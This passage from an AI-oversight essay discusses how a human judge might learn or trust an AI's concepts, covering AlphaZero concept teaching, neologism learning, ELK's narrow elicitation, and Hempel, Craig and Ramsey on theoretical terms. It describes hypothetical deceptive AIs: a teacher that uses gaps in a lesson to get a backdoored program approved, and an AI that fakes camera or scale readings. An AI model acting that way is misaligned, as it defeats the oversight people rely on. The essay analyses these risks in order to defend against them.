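They suggest that a language model may favour representations tied to words because its output is all words and its input is mostly words. They predict that a model that also generates images could develop similar representations tied to visual features. If they are right, language models may be unusually easy for people to understand, and findings about language models may not apply well to systems trained on proteins or games.

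To show that a concept is inexpressible, researchers would have to identify something in a network that clearly drives its behaviour, give people plenty of time and examples to learn it, and find that they still couldn't apply it to new cases. Even then, people might have failed because the teaching was poor.

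## Teaching the judge the missing concept

If a leaf question contains a concept the judge lacks, someone could teach her the concept instead of changing the question. She could then answer the original question.

A teacher can use examples to convey a concept that definitions can't. A judge can't tell which of two gloves is the left one from a description that uses only distances. But if she can see that the gloves differ, a teacher can show her one and call it a left glove. After a few more examples, she may be able to sort new gloves correctly, even though nobody has put the difference into words. The best evidence that people can learn an AI's concepts from examples comes from chess.

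### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and strong human players lacked, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023). AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it expects to turn out best. The researchers compared these chosen lines with worse ones that AlphaZero had also considered. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a vector *v* in the space of the network's activations. If *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ for those *t* moves into a worse one, the vector has to satisfy

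*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. For example, if the activations were only two numbers, (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the worse one, then *v* = (1, 0) would meet the condition and *v* = (0, 1) would not. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality goes the other way. Among the vectors that fit, the method prefers one with few nonzero entries. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the formula, so in practice the search has to exclude it.)

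To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting concepts twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was a version of AlphaZero from partway through training, selected because it chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

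The second filter was for novelty. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and positions from grandmasters' games along 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's play contained something the grandmasters' play did not. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The filter measures novelty fairly indirectly, because people may know an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

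#### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each round had about four puzzles per concept, and each player had a different set of three or four concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

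| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking the opponent to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, that sacrifice would have lost. On the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster's score went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

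Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two have in common. So the player may have learned a concept that even the researchers couldn't describe precisely, and a judge would need to do roughly the same.

There are other explanations for the improvement. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions for the same amount of time. The players may have improved with practice, or the first round may have taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this second possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it. They compared concept lessons with random positions only when the student was a neural network.

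Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error is 0.12, but the changes on the individual concepts seem to imply one of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. The result is reasonable evidence that the best players in the world can learn something useful from AlphaZero's examples, but weak evidence that they learned the specific concept. A judge without their decades of practice might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

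### New words for people and models

The grandmasters had no names for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one side has. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts. If so, interpretability is partly a communication problem, which people usually deal with by inventing words.

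A useful word leaves out most details but still conveys something. "Doomscroll" is more general than a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, which nobody needs, and more specific than "thing", which applies to so much that it conveys very little. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat". A judge with a name for an AI's concept could ask new questions about it without repeating a long definition each time.

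A new word may also prevent a false sense of understanding. OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment_M" (M for machine), as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has found yet. Such a label would also help with the SmartVault, where an AI's variable called "diamond" might track only what the camera shows.

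Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, but point out that the description could be too long and cumbersome to use. They also acknowledge that a name alone doesn't provide understanding. The concept has to be just beyond what the learner knows, so that she can reach it with help. This is why they think world champions were good students for AlphaZero.

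### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. Like other language models, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary, gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, and froze the rest of the model.

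They then took ordinary questions and added a request such as "Give me a florp answer", where "florp" stands for the new word. To teach the model that "florp" means "in a single sentence", they paired each question with a one-sentence answer they wanted and a normal answer they didn't. Training adjusted only the embedding of "florp", to make the wanted answers more likely. For each concept they used 700 questions with three answers each, and tested the word on 100 other questions.

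Next they asked the model what the word meant, though it had never seen a description of the intended meaning. In the simplest version, they asked for synonyms. In a longer one, they asked it twelve open-ended questions, such as what florp responses are like, and had a stronger model summarise the answers.

To check such a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and looked at whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. They score it by the share of the gap it closes:

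(score with the description − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score)

For instance, the model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. A description that brought the model's average down to 22 would close about half the gap. The table gives some of the results.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
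| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions often work nearly as well as the trained word, even though nobody taught the model to describe it. But a description can pass this test without being a good definition. The description of wrong answers was an instruction to give things like a random word or a string of characters, perhaps with spelling mistakes. It produced answers that scored as even more wrong than the training examples, but someone who learned the concept from it might not recognise a fluent, plausible answer that was false.

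Some of the synonyms worked on models but made no sense to people. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. So a word can affect two models in a similar way that people find baffling. If two debaters assured a judge that a definition was right, their agreement wouldn't show that she understood it as they did.

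Most of these experiments taught a model concepts that people already had. One exception was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word. A person can quickly understand this concept's definition without knowing which of two answers fits it.

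*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) later varied the training by using several forms of question about a trait, as well as direct requests, to give the model a richer grasp of the word. That might produce better definitions, but the training changes only the model. The judge still has to learn from the definitions or examples the model produces.

### Whether some concepts are out of reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in his 1989 article "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" that some concepts may be permanently out of reach for humans. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron, though electrons are real. McGinn thought humans are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Observing the brain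 doesn't show us consciousness, introspection doesn't show us the brain, and he thought no concept we could infer from either would connect the two.

Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that people never really learn new concepts. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) reconstructs his argument. Suppose a learner works out from examples that "dax" means "small or red". On Fodor's view, she does this by forming and testing hypotheses. But she couldn't test the hypothesis "small or red" unless she could already represent it, so she has learned only which of her existing concepts the word goes with. Similarly, writing a program in Python doesn't let Python express anything it couldn't express before. Fodor concluded that learning can't increase a mind's expressive power, the range of things it can represent. He also came to believe that nearly every concept with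 a one-word name is innate, including the concept of a carburettor.

If Fodor was right about expressive power, a judge whose mind lacked the basic parts of an AI's concept could never learn it. Rule and Piantadosi respond that people probably already have all the expressive power they could gain. They draw on the theory of computation, where a fairly small set of basic operations can carry out any procedure any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow such a procedure too. If that is the relevant standard, a person could in principle apply any concept that a neural network applies by calculation.

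Whether this answers McGinn depends on what it takes to have a concept. His claim is about what people can grasp, and being able to follow a procedure doesn't guarantee that. Someone could carry out every step of a face-recognition program without knowing it had anything to do with faces. But anyone who thinks an AI's concepts are closed to people would still have to say what is missing when a person can apply the concept correctly in every case.

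#### Time and memory

Whether people can express a concept doesn't determine how long they take to learn it. Rule and Piantadosi note that human thinking has strong resource limits, and that learning almost certainly changes what people can express in practice. Suppose a network performs a trillion multiplications to tell whether a protein has the unnamed pattern. A person who did one per second without a break would need about 32,000 years. The concept isn't closed to her in McGinn's sense, but she couldn't apply it in time to help a patient.

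Learning from examples may avoid the arithmetic, but it can take a long time. Twenty well-chosen examples could single out one of a million possible meanings, but a concept that takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices to specify may require around 1,000 examples. At 20 minutes each, the judge would spend more than 330 hours on them, and she might have to start again when the developers release a new model. She needs far fewer examples if she already finds the right meaning natural, which may be why expertise helps so much.

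Memory is a separate limit. Suppose a concept applies when a weighted sum of 500 measurements exceeds some threshold. Each part of the definition is familiar, but nobody can keep 500 numbers in mind. At ten seconds per measurement, one case takes about 83 minutes to work through, and a person in HCH may have only 15 minutes. She could delegate the sums to other people, but then she would know only that the concept applies, and might not know what to conclude from that.

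### Using a concept and knowing what follows from it

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that a red tomato is not also green. Part of having a concept is knowing what applying it commits you to.

A judge could end up in a similar position. Suppose an AI teaches her to recognise the protein pattern, and she identifies it correctly in 95 of 100 new proteins. The AI then argues that this patient's protein has the pattern, that the drug is safe for patients with the pattern, and that the patient should therefore take it. The judge can check the first claim. She learned nothing in training about the second, but she may feel qualified to judge it because she has become so good at recognising the pattern.

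In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", whose two rules let one infer any statement from any other. From any statement *A*, one may infer "*A* tonk *B*", and from "*A* tonk *B*", one may infer *B*. Anyone who accepts both rules can go from "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 4 tonk the drug is safe", and from there to "the drug is safe". Unlike "inert" in the earlier argument about a drug, "tonk" keeps the same meaning throughout. The argument fails because what follows from a tonk statement goes far beyond the grounds for making it. A lesson based on examples mostly teaches the judge the grounds for using a word, so the judge needs another way to check the consequences.

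### When the teacher is the system under judgment

In a debate, the teacher may also be one of the debaters, and so may have a reason to mislead the judge. Even an honest teacher can pass on its mistakes. Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so their test measures agreement with AlphaZero. That is probably a good guide to strong chess, but superhuman programs can have serious weaknesses. In 2023, researchers reported that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, badly misjudged certain circular groups of stones, and an amateur used this weakness to beat it repeatedly. A student who learned Go from KataGo might misjudge the same groups, and a test that used KataGo's moves as the answer key would mark those mistakes as correct.

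A dishonest teacher could mislead the judge without giving her a false example. Suppose an AI shows a code reviewer 50 programs and tells her which ones are "florp", a word for a kind of reliability that programmers have never named. The labels are accurate, and she learns to predict them. None of the 50 programs contains a backdoor, so she can't tell from them whether a florp program can have one. If the AI then submits a florp program with a backdoor, she may approve it.

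The opposing debater could object by showing her a florp program with a backdoor. This would work well if he knew about the gap in the lesson and she knew what a backdoor was. But if she needed another concept she lacked to see the gap, he would have to teach her that one first, and she would have the same reasons to distrust him.

Lessons can also replace concepts the judge needs. As with imitative generalisation, she might adopt a way of thinking that improves her predictions but no longer understand the question she originally wanted to ask.

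The researchers found the concepts by looking inside AlphaZero's network and picked the example positions with a fixed procedure, which leaves a teacher less room to select them strategically. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects this work with an empirical, average-case approach to ELK. Average-case methods are useful, but a supervisor who suspects her teacher of deception has reason to worry about the unusual cases. The procedure also compared lines of play using AlphaZero's own evaluations, so it can't distinguish a valuable concept from a consistent mistake.

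### Testing the lesson independently

An independent test needs answers that don't come from the teacher. In chess, these could be the results of games against strong opponents, or evaluations from an unrelated program. For the protein pattern, they could be whether patients recovered, as long as the AI had never seen their records. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used a task that awarded points, so the researchers could measure success without relying on the machine. People who learned from machine agents earned more points than people in all-human groups, and the advantage lasted for several generations of learners. This is encouraging because people who have learned a concept could teach it to a judge without the AI.

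The teacher also shouldn't see the test. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, gave tutors the student's earlier mistakes but not the final test questions. Otherwise a tutor could prepare students for those questions and teach them little else.

A control group would show how much people learn without the lesson. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who practised a strategy by themselves with people who also received explanations written by a language model. The two groups performed about equally well. Without the practice-only group, the researchers might have credited the explanations with what people learned from practice. Researchers could repeat the AlphaZero study with one group of players who study positions that share a concept and another who study equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games that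 don't. If both groups improved equally, the players had probably learned to look for strange moves.

The choice of questions also matters. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes asking learners to predict what a robot will do in unfamiliar surroundings, which is harder to pass by memorising. But random new cases may not be enough. If the judge has learned a simpler concept that agrees with the right one 95% of the time, she has about a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 random questions. The examiners should concentrate on the 5% of cases where the two concepts disagree, though they can find these only if they have some idea of how the concepts differ.

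To test whether the judge knows what follows from the concept, the examiners would have to ask about more than whether it applies. For example, they could ask which side effects a patient with the protein pattern should expect, and what evidence would show that the pattern doesn't matter. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, measured something related, which is whether a lesson carries over to a new topic. Students helped by an AI tutor under human supervision got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who had only a written hint. The difference between the two kinds of tutor could easily be due to chance.

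None of these trials involved a teacher who wanted the learner to fail. To test that case, one team could train an AI to teach a concept with a subtle error that the team understands, and another team could see whether judges notice the error before they approve something harmful. Opposing debaters could take part, as they would in practice. If judges caught nearly all the false lessons, that would be fairly good evidence that teaching works as a remedy, at least against deceptions that people can invent.

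All these tests require cases where someone eventually learns the right answer. A judge who passes them has only a track record, like that of the process whose 1,000 claims the mathematicians confirmed, so the same problem arises when she judges questions nobody can check.

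## Whether translating only the conclusions is enough

A judge may not need the AI's concepts if the AI can state its conclusions in terms she knows, such as "the diamond is gone" or "the patient will recover". Christiano remarks that beliefs nobody can articulate may have consequences people can articulate, which suggests translating the AI's conclusions but not its reasoning.

### Narrow elicitation

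Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, so the reporter doesn't have to settle borderline cases or explain new concepts. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may be so far beyond human understanding that people can't ask about them.

Human judges mainly want to know why things look normal. Suppose a camera shows people who seem to be living happy lives. The familiar explanation is that the people are safe and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the familiar explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to describe what really happened. Its answer could even be that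 the scene looks normal by chance, as long as it doesn't give the familiar explanation when that explanation is false.

Suppose an AI thinks of the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of a lasting object, but it should say yes, because "it's the same chair" is her explanation of why the chair looks the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, a plain yes is wrong, even if the swap relied on principles she doesn't understand.

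In a second example, Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a number between 1 and 10, the machines influence his choice, and he says 7. The reporter may call this random, since Alice had no better explanation to begin with. She then asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that stored this fact, the reporter must not say he answered from what he learned at school.

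The approach is less clear when people's own concepts are mistaken. Suppose they believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and ten guests catch it at a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the word corresponds to something real that makes people ill together, but to say there was none if a poisoner made the guests ill. They don't insist on these answers, because the concept is too vague for a wrong answer to count as a clear failure. But even the answer they want in the flu case could mislead a judge, who might burn incense to sweeten the air when she should be keeping the sick guests away from everyone else.

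### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can put off the hardest questions about the future. And if things are going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, so if that becomes a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

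One tentative proposal would use narrow answers to guide an AI's actions. A person considers the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow depending on what the AI does, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal. She asks the reporter about each version and picks the one she would rather trust with later decisions. The AI predicts whom that version would pick in turn, and so on through a long chain. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

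HCH passes smaller questions to copies of the same person, but this scheme passes big questions to people who may have learned more. For example, people might need new concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. Someone later in the chain may have these concepts, so nobody has to explain them to the person at the start.

The scheme assumes that people can safely wait, and that an AI can keep them safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans. Small errors of judgement could also add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a judge who has to answer a question today and can't put it in familiar terms.

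### The theoretician's dilemma

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about theoretical terms such as "electron", which refer to things nobody can observe directly. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, set out an argument that science doesn't need such terms. According to the argument, terms that don't connect some observations with others are useless, and terms that do could be replaced by a law that connects the observations directly.

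The argument works for theoretical terms that can be replaced by their definitions. For example, a solid object floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we can state the law in terms of weight and volume instead. But most theoretical terms have no such definition, only rules that partly connect them to observations.

Hempel was writing about sciences such as physics and psychology, and he didn't apply the dispute to AI supervision. If we apply it there, the AI's concepts that the judge lacks are the theoretical terms, and the words the judge already understands are the observational ones. The observational terms can include "diamond" and "theft" as well as descriptions of what the camera shows.

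#### Craig's theorem

In 1953, the logician William Craig proved that we can remove theoretical terms from a theory without defining them. Under very mild conditions, if a theory uses both familiar and theoretical terms, there is another set of axioms that uses only the familiar terms and implies exactly the same sentences in those terms.

The usual proof numbers every possible proof in the original theory. Whenever proof number *n* ends in a sentence *A* that uses only familiar terms, the new theory gets the axiom "*A* and *A* and … and *A*", with *n* copies of *A*. Anyone can tell whether a sentence is one of these axioms by counting the copies of *A* and checking whether the proof with that number ends in *A*.

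The result is an infinite list that includes every familiar consequence as an axiom in some form. Craig said that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". A judge who asks why a patient will recover is told that the prediction is an axiom. To confirm that it belongs on the list, she has to look up the original proof, which may use the concepts she lacks.

Craig's theorem also assumes that someone has already connected the two vocabularies, so it can't replace the translator. In Hempel's account, a theory includes interpretative sentences, which link theoretical terms to familiar ones. He notes that the theorem's conditions would fail for a theory with no definite rules of interpretation. A neural network doesn't come with such rules, and finding them is the problem of ontology identification.

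#### What the replacement loses

Even with a full set of interpretative sentences, the replacement can leave out useful predictions. In Hempel's example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether. Other substances can have some of these properties. According to the theory, white phosphorus also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the surrounding air is hotter than that.

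A chemist who finds all five properties in a sample can infer that it is probably white phosphorus and predict that it will catch fire in hot air. But the theory doesn't imply that everything with the five properties is white phosphorus, so the prediction doesn't follow by logic alone. The theory's only consequences in observational terms are logical truths, so Craig's replacement yields no prediction about the sample.

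Hempel concluded that the dilemma rests on a false premise, because theories do more than connect observations by deduction. They also support probable inferences, organise knowledge economically and suggest new ideas.

This is less damaging for an AI that reports its predictions directly, since it can tell the judge that the sample has a 95% chance of catching fire. But unlike the chemist, she still can't work out what to expect from a sample that nobody has asked about, so she has to consult the AI again.

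### Ramsey sentences and Newman's objection

Another way to remove unfamiliar terms, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929, keeps more of the theory's structure. It replaces each theoretical term with a variable and says that something exists that fits the theory. For example, suppose the AI calls its protein pattern *C* and makes two claims:

1. Every patient whose blood sample turns blue in a certain test has *C*.
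2. Every patient who has *C* and takes the drug recovers.

Let *Bx* mean that patient *x*'s sample turns blue, *Dx* that *x* takes the drug, and *Rx* that *x* recovers. The Ramsey sentence is

∃*X* [∀*x*(*Bx* → *Xx*) ∧ ∀*x*((*Xx* ∧ *Dx*) → *Rx*)]

In words, there is some property *X* that every patient with a blue sample has, and everyone who has *X* and takes the drug recovers. The judge can understand this without knowing anything about *C*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains, a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences. Here, both imply that every patient with a blue sample who takes the drug recovers.

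But the judge learns nothing more than that from the Ramsey sentence. Suppose all the patients with blue samples who take the drug recover. We can then let *X* be the property of having a blue sample. The first part of the sentence is trivially true, and the second is true by assumption. So the Ramsey sentence is true even if the protein pattern doesn't exist.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. Votsis writes in *Is Structure Not Enough* that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. In their version, as given in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent, all its purely observational consequences are true, and the world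 contains the right number of objects. The drug example needs no extra objects, but a theory with a million hidden particles would need at least a million objects to stand in for them. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that the Ramsey sentence adds only this claim about the number of objects to the claim that the theory fits the observations.

Some philosophers think the objection goes too far. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, argues that the charge of triviality leaves out the central role of observation in science. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading on which knowledge of structure is far from trivial, because we learn how objects are related, though not which objects they are. We could also require *X* to be a genuine biological property, but someone would then have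 to decide which properties are genuine.

The objection matters to a judge of an AI for a more practical reason. Suppose a reporter tells the owner of the SmartVault that something in the building guarantees that the camera will show a diamond. This is true whether that thing is a diamond or a photo of one taped over the lens. The owner therefore has to use the word "diamond" in her question, and the reporter has to mean the same thing by it as she does.

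Ramsey sentences can also make a debate pointless. Suppose Alice says a patient has *C* and Bob denies it. The patient's sample didn't turn blue, and she hasn't taken the drug. If we put each debater's claim into the Ramsey sentence, Alice's becomes "some property fits the theory, and this patient has it", and Bob's becomes "some property fits the theory, and this patient lacks it". Both can be true, because they can be about different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty in using Ramsey sentences to represent scientific reasoning.

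### What the judge can still check

Translating only the conclusions gives the translator less to do, but the judge still has to know that she can trust the translator. She can't tell from a conclusion in plain words whether it came from a direct translator or a human simulator.

Breaking up the question helps the judge organise the decision, but it doesn't give her that assurance. Suppose she wants to know whether a patient should take the drug. She might ask how likely the patient is to recover with and without it, and what the side effects would be. She understands these questions but can't answer them, so she asks the AI. If it gives only conclusions, all she can check is its record, and a good record on questions people can check may not extend to the others.

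Debate can help when a conclusion has other consequences the judge can test. If Alice says that the diamond is on the pedestal, Bob can point out that the pedestal should then be bearing its weight. The judge can read a scale without understanding either debater's reasoning. But for some questions, the tests are slow or dangerous. In the SmartVault, the AI might also have anticipated the test and made the scale show the expected weight.

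#### Relevant and comprehensible answers

If people can't understand the AI's reasoning, it may be unclear what a reporter could say that would be both relevant and understandable. A commenter raised this worry on a page of short posts by Ray, an Alignment Forum user. The commenter had assumed that ELK was about finding some understandable fact that would change a person's mind about a plan. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond. Would it count as success if the system never mentioned the theft, but told the owner something else that made her reject the plan? The commenter thought ELK couldn't both require relevant, comprehensible answers and cover cases where people can't understand the true explanation.

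The reply, apparently from one of the ELK researchers, was that the predictor's model may work "just because". A full argument that the diamond is there would have to show that the model describes reality well and implies the diamond is there. Debate has trouble with arguments like this. In ELK, however, the person asks about something and the system reports what its model implies about it, rather than choosing a persuasive piece of information or making something up. The commenter agreed that this resolved the confusion.

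Translating only the conclusions works well for the stolen diamond. The reply answers the owner's question in terms she chose, so it is relevant and she can understand it. But she never gets an argument for it, so her trust has to come from how developers trained the reporter. She also gets no warning about things she doesn't know to ask about.

### Harms with no familiar description

Some of those things could matter a lot. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has designed to make people value paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a person decides to devote her life to making them. She can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand from ordinary random influences. Such a plan could therefore undermine the chain of delegation, since every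 person in the chain might approve of the next.

Their proposed solution doesn't require her to understand the manipulation. Suppose she could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them beforehand. In 999 cases, she ends up thinking that a life of making paperclips would be a waste, and in the other she loves the idea. The AI can give little weight to the unusual conclusion because it came from a choice that seemed unimportant.

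This rule can fail when the unusual case is the healthy one. If most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, a sane person breathing ordinary air would be the unusual case. Christiano and colleagues would therefore allow for conditions similar to those people are adapted to. The AI would also have to report what would have happened if it, or some adversary, had acted differently, which may require more than a solution to ELK. They call the proposal their best guess and say that much more work is needed to tell whether it is viable.

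### The decompositions that survive

With a trustworthy translator, people could still break down their own decision and let the reporter answer the leaf questions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If the AI assembled one from atoms, there may be no clear answer to whether it is a real strawberry. But a person can ask where it came from. If it grew on a plant, she can ask where the plant came from, and so on, until she reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the reporter answers at some point that something happened for reasons she can't understand, she knows the familiar history ends there.

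A person in HCH could hand each of these questions to someone else, and a team could ask far more of them than one person. In the SmartVault, one member could ask about the diamond, another about the camera, and a third about what the guards will remember. Two debaters could argue over which question the owner should ask next. If Bob suspects a fake, he can tell the owner to ask whether the diamond on the pedestal is the one she put there.

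The team wouldn't have to reject every plan that works in an unfamiliar way. A new lock might keep the diamond safe by a principle nobody understands, and a trustworthy reporter could confirm that the diamond is there and that the camera is showing it. But if Alice and Bob disagree about whether the lock's principle will still hold next winter, the owner can't settle the dispute by following their arguments and can only ask the reporter what it predicts.
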